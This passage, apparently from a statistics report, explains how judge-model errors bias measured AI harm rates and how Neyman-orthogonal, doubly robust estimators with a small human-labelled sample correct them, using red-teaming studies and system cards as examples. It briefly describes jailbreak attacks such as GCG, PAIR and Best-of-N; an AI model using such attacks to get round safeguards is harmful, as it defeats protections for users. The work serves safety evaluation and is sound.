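# Correcting LLM-judge error in harm rates with Neyman-orthogonal estimators and a small human-labelled sample

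## What is a harm rate, and what data are there to estimate it?

A harm rate is the share of an AI system's responses that people would call harmful. Developers look at harm rates before they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models, safeguards and methods of attack. Reading thousands of responses takes people a long time, so evaluators often have another language model label the responses and count how many it flags as harmful. That model makes mistakes, which can make the count too high or too low. One remedy is to have people label a small sample of the same responses, measure the model's mistakes on that sample and adjust the count.

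Survey samplers call this adjustment the difference estimator, missing-data researchers call it augmented inverse-probability weighting, and machine-learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference (PPI). The versions differ in detail, but they are all Neyman orthogonal, which means, roughly, that small errors in predicting the human labels have no first-order effect on the estimated rate. The adjustment can still go wrong, and whether it does depends a good deal on how the evaluator defined the rate and collected the labels.

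### Which responses, and what counts as harm

A model has a harm rate only for a given set of prompts, under given settings and by a given criterion of harm. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about the attack success rate, the figure researchers usually report from red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output).

The same model can have very different harm rates in different settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test of harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the developer interface, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), 94.67% of responses were harmless. On claude.ai, with a near-final version of the product's system prompt, 99.53% were harmless. The harm rates were therefore 5.33% and 0.47%, an elevenfold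 difference.

The prompts also need scrutiny. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten prompts from the "Political Activities" category of a published test set, all supposedly asking for something that OpenAI's usage policy forbids. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would be plainly fine for two. A high harm rate on such prompts is weak evidence of danger.

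A harm rate also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. If a prompt has probability p of drawing a harmful response on one try, the chance of at least one harmful response in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392 (the number of tries in one published attack), that chance is 98%. On a set of 160 prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues got a rate of 0.83 from Llama 2 7B Chat by sampling 50 responses per prompt at a high randomness setting and counting a prompt if any of its responses succeeded. The study that supplied the prompts had reported 0.31 for the same model from single responses. The judges were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. Both rates are valid, but the first is the share of prompts with at least one success in 50 tries, and the second is the share of single responses that succeeded. In this report, the harm rate is always a share of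 responses.

Researchers seldom state their criterion for harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness. Another 23 gave no definition, 23 took one from earlier work, and 18 left it to the model used for evaluation (some papers fall into more than one group). The review covers papers from major academic venues that describe their work as red teaming, so it may not reflect practice inside companies. Still, in most of these papers the criterion came with a borrowed data set, classifier or prompt.

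A strict criterion and a lenient one can give quite different harm rates on the same text. Anthropic describes its own grading as deliberately conservative. In one case, the model refused to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic failed responses of this kind because of the procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. An evaluator who checked only whether the user got the dose would have passed this one.

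### Judge labels and human labels

Suppose an evaluator has settled all this and holds N responses. Write Y = 1 for a response that a human labeller calls harmful under the stated criterion, and Y = 0 for any other. This is the human label, and the harm rate θ is its average over the set:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i$$

The evaluator would need N human labels to compute θ directly. Instead, the evaluator has a judge, a language model or trained classifier that labels every response cheaply. Its label is Ŷ, again 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Averaging Ŷ over all N responses, in place of the human labels, gives the plug-in estimate, which is generally biased.

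Some judges return a score, and the evaluator has to choose a cutoff that turns it into a label. This choice can matter more than the choice of judge. One of the judges that Wan and colleagues tested rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. When they counted every score of 3 or more as harmful, the harm rate was 4.6%. When they counted only the maximum score, as some of the reviewed papers do, the same scores gave a rate of 1.3%. A second judge, with a 0–10 scale, had a rate that varied only from 5.6% to 6.2% across cutoffs, because most of its scores were near the two ends of the scale.

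Human labels have problems too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes two decades of human evaluation of machine-written text in which researchers defined their criteria inconsistently, or gave annotators instructions so vague that people understood the task differently. It adds that on contested subjects such as hate speech, disagreement between annotators can be informative and need not mean careless work. The statistical literature mostly sets this aside. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for instance, assumes that annotators agree or that a fixed protocol settles their disputes, and treats the resulting labels as the truth. This is workable if θ is understood as the rate that this labelling procedure would find if it covered every response. No correction can fix a bad criterion, because the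 corrected estimate targets whatever the human labels record.

Two probabilities describe how a judge errs. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes:

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1), \qquad \text{specificity} = P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=0)$$

A miss (a harmful response that the judge passes) lowers sensitivity, and a false alarm (a harmless response that it flags) lowers specificity. Youden's J combines the two as sensitivity + specificity − 1. Equivalently, J is the rate at which the judge flags harmful responses minus the rate at which it flags harmless ones. A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge that flags both kinds equally often has J = 0, and its labels carry no information about harm, even if most of them are correct. A judge with a negative J flags harmless responses more often than harmful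 ones, so flipping its labels would make J positive.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend J, or a rescaled version of it, for choosing between judges. They argue that ordinary accuracy depends on how common harm is, while sensitivity and specificity do not, because each is computed within one class. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses are violations. Judge A catches 76% of them and passes 85% of the rest; judge B catches 57% and passes 92%. B has the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). J does not change when harm of the same kind becomes rarer, but it can change when the kind of harm changes, because a judge may be good at spotting weapons advice and poor at spotting fake news.

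To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the evaluator needs responses labelled by both the judge and a human. All N responses have a judge label, and m of them, the human-labelled sample, also have a human label. A response's labelling probability, π, is the chance that a person labels it. In the simplest design the evaluator draws the m responses at random, so π = m/N for every response. In other designs π varies, for example when people look mostly at responses the judge flagged. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) calls such arrangements "mixed human-AI judge designs" and demonstrates one by comparing three models on 80 items each, with 25 human labels for calibration. In Lee and colleagues' version, the human-labelled responses form a separate calibration set outside the responses under test. The separation makes little difference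 unless the two sets come from different sources, in which case it makes a large one.

### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

Suppose a person labels m randomly chosen responses and finds a share θ̂ of them harmful. A different random m would have given a slightly different share. The standard error is the typical size of that variation, and for a share it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta\,(1-\hat\theta)}{m}}$$

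A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a rule that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of θ̂. Coverage is the proportion of repeated samples in which the interval actually contains the true value, and it can be below 95%.

The textbook confidence interval is often misleading for harm rates, because it relies on large samples and works badly for shares near zero. If the true rate is 4.6%, the standard error with 100 labels is 2.1 percentage points, nearly half the rate itself. With 50 labels, there is about a 9% chance that the sample contains no harmful responses. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval of no width, wrongly implying that the model has been shown to be safe. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated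 evaluations with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and found that nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 data points. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula whose width does not shrink to zero when no harmful responses are found. For no harmful responses out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 7.1%, which seems a reasonable range for so small a sample.

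An interval also depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The point estimates may be nearly the same, but the estimate for the wider universe needs a wider interval because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of it. Similarly, if people have labelled all N responses, the harm rate for that set is known exactly, but the rate for all the prompts that might have been in the set is still uncertain.

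### A data set with both kinds of label

Wan and colleagues also ran an experiment whose results are unusually convenient for testing corrections, because every response in one half of it has both a human label and eight judge labels. They took all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely reused test set, and put them to two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, under two attacks, GCG and refusal-direction ablation. That produced 2,080 responses. The first author then labelled the 1,040 GCG responses by hand. (In the notation above, π was 1 for the GCG responses and 0 for the others, so the human labels give no direct information about the second attack.)

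The annotator wrote the criterion after a pilot round on 520 other responses and finalised it before the real labelling began. For severe requests, such as hacking, weapons or serious violence, a response counted as harmful if the model agreed and gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not quite work. For milder requests, such as fake news or insults, a response counted only if its content could plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes did not count. Refusals and off-topic answers never counted. For example, one model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for sauce, and the annotator labelled the response harmless. The annotator could not see the judges' verdicts while labelling.

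By this criterion, 48 of the 1,040 responses (4.6%) were harmful. Llama-2 produced 22 of them in 520 responses (4.2%) and Llama-3 produced 26 in 520 (5.0%). If we treat the responses as a sample from a wider population, the pooled rate has a standard error of 0.65 percentage points and a 95% Wilson interval from 3.5% to 6.1%.

Three of the eight judges were classifiers: Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI's Moderation service. Four were prompts for GPT-4o, two of which spelled out criteria for harm. The last was a list of 37 refusal phrases, and any response that contained none of them was labelled harmful. The list is hardly a judge in the usual sense, and it includes the single word "never", but it gives every response a label, so its errors can be calculated in the same way. The table gives each judge's errors against the human labels. The last three columns are calculated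 from the counts, with 48 harmful and 992 harmless responses as denominators.

| Judge | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.917 |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 7 | 27 | 0.854 | 0.973 | 0.827 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.563 | 0.994 | 0.556 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 0.271 | 0.955 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 0.667 | 0.984 | 0.651 |
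| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 0.792 | 0.988 | 0.780 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, criteria | 7 | 24 | 0.854 | 0.976 | 0.830 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, criteria | 9 | 8 | 0.813 | 0.992 | 0.804 |

Accuracy is a poor measure of the judges in this table because only 48 of the 1,040 responses are harmful. A judge that labelled every response harmless would be right 95% of the time. OpenAI Moderation makes 80 errors, so it is right 92% of the time, but it misses 35 of the 48 harmful responses.

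Wan and colleagues rank the judges by Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. The yes/no GPT-4o judge with criteria comes first at 0.81, just ahead of Llama Guard 3 at 0.79. Ranked by J instead, Llama Guard 3 comes first by a clear margin. The rankings differ because J gives false alarms on 1% of the harmless responses the same weight as misses on 1% of the harmful ones, and here there are about twenty times as many harmless responses as harmful ones.

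The sensitivity estimates are also much less precise than the specificity estimates, since they rest on only 48 harmful responses. For Llama Guard 3, the 95% Wilson interval is 83% to 98% for sensitivity and 97% to 99% for specificity. This imprecision is a good reason to publish sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, as the checklist in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends. These intervals come from over a thousand human labels, and an evaluator with only 100 would expect to find four or five harmful responses among them.

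The judges' errors are systematic. All eight judges passed 918 of the responses and flagged 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which include 39 of the 48 harmful responses. Some of the disagreement arises because the judges define harm differently. OpenAI Moderation, for example, has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to misinformation requests. Some of it is plain error, as when OpenAI Moderation, which sees only the response, flags a refusal for mentioning bombs. The counts in the table pool the two Llama models, although some judges' errors differ between them, and every count depends on one annotator's reading of one criterion.

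## How wrong is the rate if the judge's verdicts are simply counted?

The size of the error depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A judge flags a response in two situations: the response is harmful and the judge catches it, or the response is harmless and the judge raises a false alarm. Caught responses make up θ × sensitivity of the set, and false alarms make up (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity). The expected plug-in estimate, p, is the sum:

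$$p = \theta\cdot\text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Subtracting θ leaves the bias:

$$p-\theta = (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity}) - \theta\,(1-\text{sensitivity})$$

False alarms raise the estimate and misses lower it. When harm is rare, the judge has many more opportunities for a false alarm than for a miss.

### A true rate of 1%

Suppose the true harm rate is 1% and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity labels 10,000 responses. This is a good judge, whose J of 0.88 would have ranked second among the eight that Wan and colleagues tested. On average, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful responses and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Counting its verdicts therefore gives an expected 288 harmful responses, or 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate. The judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, is only 31%.

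The textbook 95% interval around 2.88% runs from about 2.55% to 3.21%. It is a valid interval for how often this judge flags responses, but it lies well above the true harm rate of 1%. More data make the problem worse because the interval tightens around the wrong number. With 100 responses, the interval would contain the true rate about 88% of the time, mostly because it is wide. With 1,000 responses, coverage drops to about 2%, and with 10,000 it is practically zero.

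The formula for p can also be written with Youden's J:

$$p = (1-\text{specificity}) + J\,\theta$$

For this judge, p is 2% plus 0.88 times the true rate.

| True harm rate | Expected plug-in estimate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% |
| 0.1% | 2.09% |
| 1% | 2.88% |
| 5% | 6.40% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 46.0% |

A model that never produced a harmful response would still score 2%. This floor also makes improvements look smaller. If a developer halved the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, the expected estimate would fall from 2.88% to 2.44%, a drop of only 15%.

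The two kinds of error cancel at one particular harm rate, where false alarms and misses are equally numerous:

$$\theta^{*} = \frac{1-\text{specificity}}{2-\text{sensitivity}-\text{specificity}}$$

The break-even rate here is 0.02/0.12, or 16.7%. The judge overestimates harm when the true rate is below this and underestimates it when the true rate is above. Lee and colleagues work through a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. Its errors cancel when 75% of answers are good, so it overestimates the share of good answers across most of the range. The break-even rate is useful mainly for guessing the direction of the bias, since an evaluator who knew the true rate was at that point would not need the judge.

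### Why high accuracy does not mean a small bias

A judge's accuracy depends on its total number of errors, while the bias in the counted rate depends on the difference between false alarms and misses. With F false alarms and M misses among N responses, the accuracy is 1 − (F + M)/N and the bias is (F − M)/N. The bias therefore can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy in either direction. But that limit is in percentage points, and for a rare harm a couple of points is large relative to the true rate.

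The judge in the 1% case makes 208 errors in 10,000 responses, so it agrees with the human labels 97.9% of the time. That accuracy still allows a bias of up to 2.08 percentage points on a true rate of 1%, and the actual bias is 1.88 points. For accuracy alone to guarantee an estimate within 0.1 points of a true rate of 1%, it would have to reach 99.9%.

Conversely, a mediocre judge can have no bias. In Wan and colleagues' data, the GPT-4o judge with the 1–5 scale made 16 misses and 16 false alarms, so its plug-in estimate was exactly right. Llama Guard 3 had the highest J, but its estimate was 6.3% instead of 4.6%. The GPT-4o judge's errors cancelled exactly by luck, and they would not have done so if harm had been more or less common.

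### When the judge errs differently on different models

Evaluators often mainly want to know which of two models is safer. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both, its false-positive rate cancels out, and the expected difference between the estimates is J times the true difference. This shrinks the expected gap but keeps the models in the right order as long as J is positive.

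This no longer holds if the judge's errors differ between the models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected plug-in estimates are 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first model, against 90% and 70% on the second. When harm is rare, a much smaller difference in the judge's errors can distort the comparison. If two models both have a true rate of 1%, and the judge's specificity is 98% on one and 97% on the other, the expected estimates are 2.88% and 3.87%, which makes the second model look a third more harmful.

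Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a case in which two judges ranked two models in opposite orders. It comes from a 2024 paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion. A rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Haiku looked safer. A ChatGPT judge put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet, so Sonnet looked safer. These figures don't show which ranking is right. But judges with a positive J would agree on the ranking, sampling noise aside, if each had the same error rates on both models. So if both judges had a positive J, at least one must have had different error rates on the two models, whatever criterion of harm is used as the reference.

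A plausible explanation for this is that a judge can repeatedly mislabel one model's style of response. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive safe way of responding that both their rule-based judge and their GPT-4 judge often labelled harmful, and that this rarely happened with other models.

### An audit of judges on attacked models

Judges' errors can also vary with the attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Leo Schwinn's group at the Technical University of Munich and its co-authors tested four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They sampled 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and put them to four open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They compared five conditions:

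- direct prompting, which sends the request unaltered and samples responses to it
- GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to the request
- GCG-REINFORCE, which optimises the string using feedback from a judge
- PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request
- Best-of-N, which tries many randomly altered copies of the request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful

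People scored each response from 1 to 5 for compliance, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. A response could therefore count as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves, and hired labellers, who first had to pass a ten-example quiz, labelled another 4,272. In a check of 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, agreement on harmful versus harmless was 95%.

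That makes 6,642 labels, which matches the abstract, and the 6,442 in the introduction appears to be a typo. The paper also describes 1,437 responses as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%). These percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the total. The counts look right, because the paper also reports fewer responses at each higher harm score.

For the main comparison, the group balanced the data so that half the responses for each model and attack were harmful, which left 2,746 responses. On balanced data, a random guesser is right 50% of the time, and J is twice the accuracy minus 1. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B (J = −0.10) and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model (J = 0.16).

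A different cutoff would not have made the judges reliable. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores would give 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

Taking a vote among the judges seems unlikely to help either, because they tend to misjudge the same responses. When the other three judges all got a response wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, and another's from 59% to 30%.

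However, the "coin flip" in the title describes results on an unusually hard set of responses. Most attempted attacks produce a refusal or something irrelevant, and labelling all of those responses would have used up the budget. So the group first ran a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, and people labelled only the responses it flagged. The four judges under test therefore got little credit for passing obvious refusals, which are very common in an ordinary evaluation. On a full set of responses their specificity would probably be far higher, as it was for the two that Wan and colleagues also tested. The audit also provides no evidence about harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed. Its clearest evidence on false alarms is about StrongREJECT itself, since 78% of the flagged responses that people labelled were harmless.

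The group then corrected the attacks' success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, which removes false alarms but does not add back harmful responses that the judge missed. The rates for several attacks fell considerably. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The paper plots these drops but does not give their sizes in the text. For scale, a reported success rate of 50% would become 11% at a precision of 22%.

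### Why more attempts mean more false alarms

Best-of-N is especially vulnerable because it gives the judge so many chances to be wrong. The formula for at least one success in K tries also applies to false alarms. If a model never responds harmfully to a request, and a judge with a specificity of 98% makes independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% after 50 responses and 98% after 200. The Best-of-N runs in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made up to 10,000 attempts per request, enough to make a false alarm almost certain even at a specificity of 99.9%. Real errors are not independent, since a judge that passes one refusal will usually pass a similar one, so false alarms still accumulate, but more slowly than this.

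Keeping only the highest-scoring response selects for the judge's mistakes. A response can score high because it is harmful or because the judge scored it wrongly, and in a large pool of mostly harmless responses, many of the top scores are errors. A single reported success is therefore weaker evidence of harm when the model is safer. If the judge from the 1% case labels responses from a model with a true rate of 0.1%, only 4% of the responses it flags are harmful.

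GCG-REINFORCE carries a further risk because it uses a judge's score to steer the attack, so it may end up searching for responses that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. Schwinn's group found that human ratings of harm did not rise consistently as the attacks progressed, but this evidence is weakened because the StrongREJECT filter had already removed most refusals from the early stages. The group advises collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first, which seems sensible if people then read them.

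### What laboratories report

Evaluators seldom publish the figures a reader needs to work out the bias. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that jailbreaking studies rarely assess the judge separately for each model under test, and report the results even more rarely. Developers' safety reports have a similar gap.

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives margins of ±0.73 and ±0.08 percentage points for the harmless rates that correspond to harm rates of 5.33% and 0.47%. The section on harmful requests does not specify whether a person or a model did the grading, give a figure for agreement with human labels, or correct for grading errors. Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts to describe how the model behaved, not to measure the grader's errors.

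The grader flagged 0.47% of the responses on claude.ai, so at most 0.47% were false alarms. Unless it missed a great deal of harm, its specificity there was at least about 99.5%, far better than the judge's in the 1% case. But the true rate could be zero if every flagged response was a false alarm, or 0.94% if there were no false alarms and the grader missed half the harm. Both differ from the flagged rate by much more than a margin of 0.08 points.

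Published rates can also change for reasons that the margins don't cover. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a harmless rate of 98.51% for Claude Fable 5 on claude.ai. In the September card for Fable 5.1, it reported 99.54% for the same model. The implied harm rate fell from 1.49% to 0.46%, with margins of only ±0.14 and ±0.07 points. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine evaluation updates but doesn't say what changed. A general change in grading seems unlikely, because Fable 5's rate through the developer interface stayed at 96.94%.

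OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns more explicitly that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and data sets change over time. Its main safety measure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions comply with OpenAI's policies. The section on that measure gives no error rate for the grader, no figure for human agreement and no correction.

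The direction of any bias in OpenAI's figures is also hard to guess. OpenAI built the test from conversations that its existing models handled badly, so harm should be more common than in ordinary use, and misses could matter as much as false alarms. In a separate jailbreak test, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n attempts. A single false alarm then turns a success into a failure, and the chance of a false alarm grows with n.

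## What is Neyman orthogonality, and how does it protect the estimate from judge error?

Neyman orthogonality means that small errors in predicting the human labels have no first-order effect on the estimated rate. It is named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced the idea in 1959. When the human labels are chosen at random, judge errors of any size cause no bias in the estimated harm rate, which is more protection than the definition requires.

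### The judge's label as a prediction

Let X stand for everything the evaluator knows about a response before a person labels it: the prompt, the text and the judge's label. Define

$$\mu(X) = E[Y \mid X]$$

This is the chance that a human labeller would call such a response harmful. Its average is the harm rate, θ = E[μ(X)]. (E is an average over the population that the N responses come from.)

μ is called a nuisance function because the evaluator doesn't know it and needs it only to estimate θ. The judge supplies an estimate of it, μ̂. Taking the judge's labels at face value means setting μ̂(X) = Ŷ, so the predicted chance of harm is 100% for every flagged response and zero for the rest. For the judge in the 1% case, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the true chances are about 31% for a flagged response and 0.1% for an unflagged one.

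To see how much such errors matter, add an error of any shape h(X) and size t to the true function, and average the result:

$$E[\mu(X) + t\,h(X)] = \theta + t\,E[h(X)]$$

The derivative with respect to t is E[h(X)], so an average error in the predictions shifts the plug-in estimate by the same amount. For the judge in the 1% case, the error Ŷ − μ(X) averages 1.88 percentage points, which raises the estimated rate by 1.88 points.

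Replacing the judge with a trained model doesn't avoid this problem. Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning*, points out that with a plug-in estimate, finding a single average is about as hard as finding the whole function μ. Machine-learning methods also deliberately accept some bias by smoothing or shrinking their predictions to keep them stable. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, simulated the related problem of estimating a treatment effect, using a random forest for the nuisance function. The true function was smooth and simple, which should have suited the forest, but the conventional estimate was still badly biased. An orthogonal estimate on the same simulated data was approximately unbiased.

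### The orthogonal score

Let R = 1 if a person labelled the response and R = 0 otherwise, so that π(X) = P(R = 1 | X) is the labelling probability. The orthogonal score for the harm rate is

$$\psi = \mu(X) + \frac{R}{\pi(X)}\,\bigl(Y-\mu(X)\bigr) - \theta$$

A score is a function of the data and the unknowns that averages zero at the true values. The evaluator replaces μ and π with estimates, sets the average of the score over all N responses to zero, and solves for θ:

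$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat\mu(X_i) + \frac{R_i}{\hat\pi(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i)\bigr)\right]$$

The estimate is a prediction plus a correction. The prediction covers every response, while the correction covers only the human-labelled ones. The correction compares each human label with the prediction and weights the difference by 1/π, where π is the probability that a response is labelled. If people label 5% of the responses at random, each labelled response counts 20 times.

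Now add an error t·h(X) to μ again. The prediction rises by t·h, and the correction falls by (R/π)·t·h. The derivative of the average score is

$$E\!\left[h(X) - \frac{R}{\pi(X)}\,h(X)\right] = E\!\left[h(X)\left(1-\frac{E[R\mid X]}{\pi(X)}\right)\right] = 0$$

because E[R | X] is π(X) by definition. On average, the human-labelled sample contains the same error as the full set, so the correction takes out exactly what the prediction put in.

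For an error in the labelling probability, replace π with π + t·g(X). Only the correction depends on π, and the derivative at t = 0 is

$$-E\!\left[\frac{g(X)}{\pi(X)^2}\,R\,\bigl(Y-\mu(X)\bigr)\right] = -E\!\left[\frac{g(X)}{\pi(X)}\,E\bigl[Y-\mu(X)\mid X\bigr]\right] = 0$$

Errors in the weights have no first-order effect on the estimate when μ is correct, because the weights multiply the differences between the human labels and μ(X), which then average zero. This assumes that, among responses with the same X, the chance of getting a human label doesn't depend on what that label would be. Random selection guarantees this.

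Chernozhukov and colleagues define orthogonality in the same way for any score. Write η for the nuisance functions together and η₀ for their true values. The score is Neyman orthogonal if it averages zero at the truth and

$$\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\,E\bigl[\psi(\theta,\ \eta_0 + r(\eta-\eta_0))\bigr]\right|_{r=0} = 0$$

for every η that the estimates might plausibly take. This is a derivative along the straight line from the true functions to the wrong ones. The Rogan–Gladen estimator has no such protection against errors in the sensitivity and specificity it takes as inputs, and an error in either moves its estimate directly.

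### The exact bias

A zero derivative covers only small errors, but for the harm rate the bias from errors of any size is easy to work out. Suppose for now that μ̂ and π̂ are fixed functions. Among responses with the same X, the correction averages (π/π̂)(μ − μ̂). Adding the prediction and subtracting the truth gives

$$E[\hat\theta]-\theta = E\!\left[\hat\mu + \frac{\pi}{\hat\pi}(\mu-\hat\mu) - \mu\right] = E\!\left[(\hat\mu-\mu)\left(1-\frac{\pi}{\hat\pi}\right)\right]$$

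If the evaluator chose the human-labelled sample at random, π is known, so π/π̂ is 1. The bias is then zero for any sample size and any judge, even one that flags responses by coin flip. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this for PPI, the version that sets μ̂ = Ŷ, in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

The bias is also zero if μ̂ is correct, however wrong π̂ may be. That is double robustness.

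When both the judge and the assumed labelling probability π̂ are wrong, the bias is the average of the judge's error multiplied by 1 − π/π̂, where π is the true labelling probability. Suppose an evaluator sends 5% of the responses to human labellers, who skip a tenth of them for reasons unrelated to the content, so π is 4.5%. If the evaluator still uses 5% for π̂, then 1 − π/π̂ is 0.1, and the judge's 1.88-point error in the 1% case shrinks to 0.19 points.

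The product of the two errors is much larger when they fall on the same responses. Suppose instead that people label everything the judge passed but skip half of what it flagged, perhaps because those responses are unpleasant to read. Only about 1.4% of the intended labels are missing, but they are missing where the judge is least reliable, since 69% of its flags are false alarms. The bias is 0.5 × 0.0288 × 0.69, or about 1 percentage point, which doubles the estimated rate.

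Kennedy shows that if π̂ is never below some ε > 0, the bias is at most 1/ε times the product of the root-mean-square errors of π̂ and μ̂. The bias becomes negligible beside the sampling error if each of these two errors shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 observations, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and the usual scale of sampling error, 1/√n, is 0.01, so each function can be much less accurate than the final estimate. Every kind of response also needs some chance of a human label, because the bound becomes useless as ε approaches zero. If people never label one kind of response, the human labels provide no check on the judge there.

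### Orthogonality and double robustness are different properties

*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) calls orthogonality a local robustness property, meaning that the estimate is robust when every nuisance function is slightly wrong. Double robustness is a global property because it allows one nuisance function to be very wrong as long as the other is right.

A doubly robust score is also orthogonal, because if the bias is zero for every μ̂, its derivative with respect to μ̂ is zero too. An orthogonal score isn't always doubly robust. Kennedy's example is the expected density, which is the average height of a probability density over the data. Its orthogonal estimate has a bias equal to minus the integrated squared error in the estimated density. Small errors in that density hardly matter, but large ones do, and no other nuisance function can make up for them.

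For the harm rate, the two properties coincide because the score is linear in μ and linear in the weight 1/π, and a straight line with zero slope at one point has zero slope everywhere.

Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, tested double robustness on 1,000 simulated data sets of 500 people each. The outcome's true average was 1, and its probability of being missing depended on a person's other characteristics. They fitted a correct and a deliberately wrong model for each nuisance function. The "weighting only" method averages the observed outcomes, each divided by its estimated probability of being observed, without using any predictions.

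| Method | Model for μ | Model for π | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | correct | not used | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Prediction only | wrong | not used | −0.36 | 0.12 |
| Weighting only | not used | correct | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Weighting only | not used | wrong | −0.31 | 0.12 |
| Doubly robust | correct | correct | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Doubly robust | wrong | correct | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| Doubly robust | correct | wrong | 0.00 | 0.04 |
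| Doubly robust | wrong | wrong | −0.32 | 0.12 |

The doubly robust method removed nearly all the bias when at least one model was correct, and it was as precise as prediction alone when both were. When both were wrong, it was about as biased as weighting alone. In a companion simulation with a true treatment effect of 2, the doubly robust estimate with two wrong models was off by 0.92, compared with 0.86 for weighting alone with the same wrong model for π. Kang and Schafer (2007) concluded more generally that in at least some settings "two wrong models are not better than one."

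Bang and Robins defend the routine use of doubly robust estimators because, with observational data, nobody can be sure that either model is correct, and these estimators need only one of them to be. An evaluator who picks the human-labelled sample at random is in a much stronger position, because they set the labelling probabilities themselves and so know that one of the two models is correct.

### The influence function and the best possible precision

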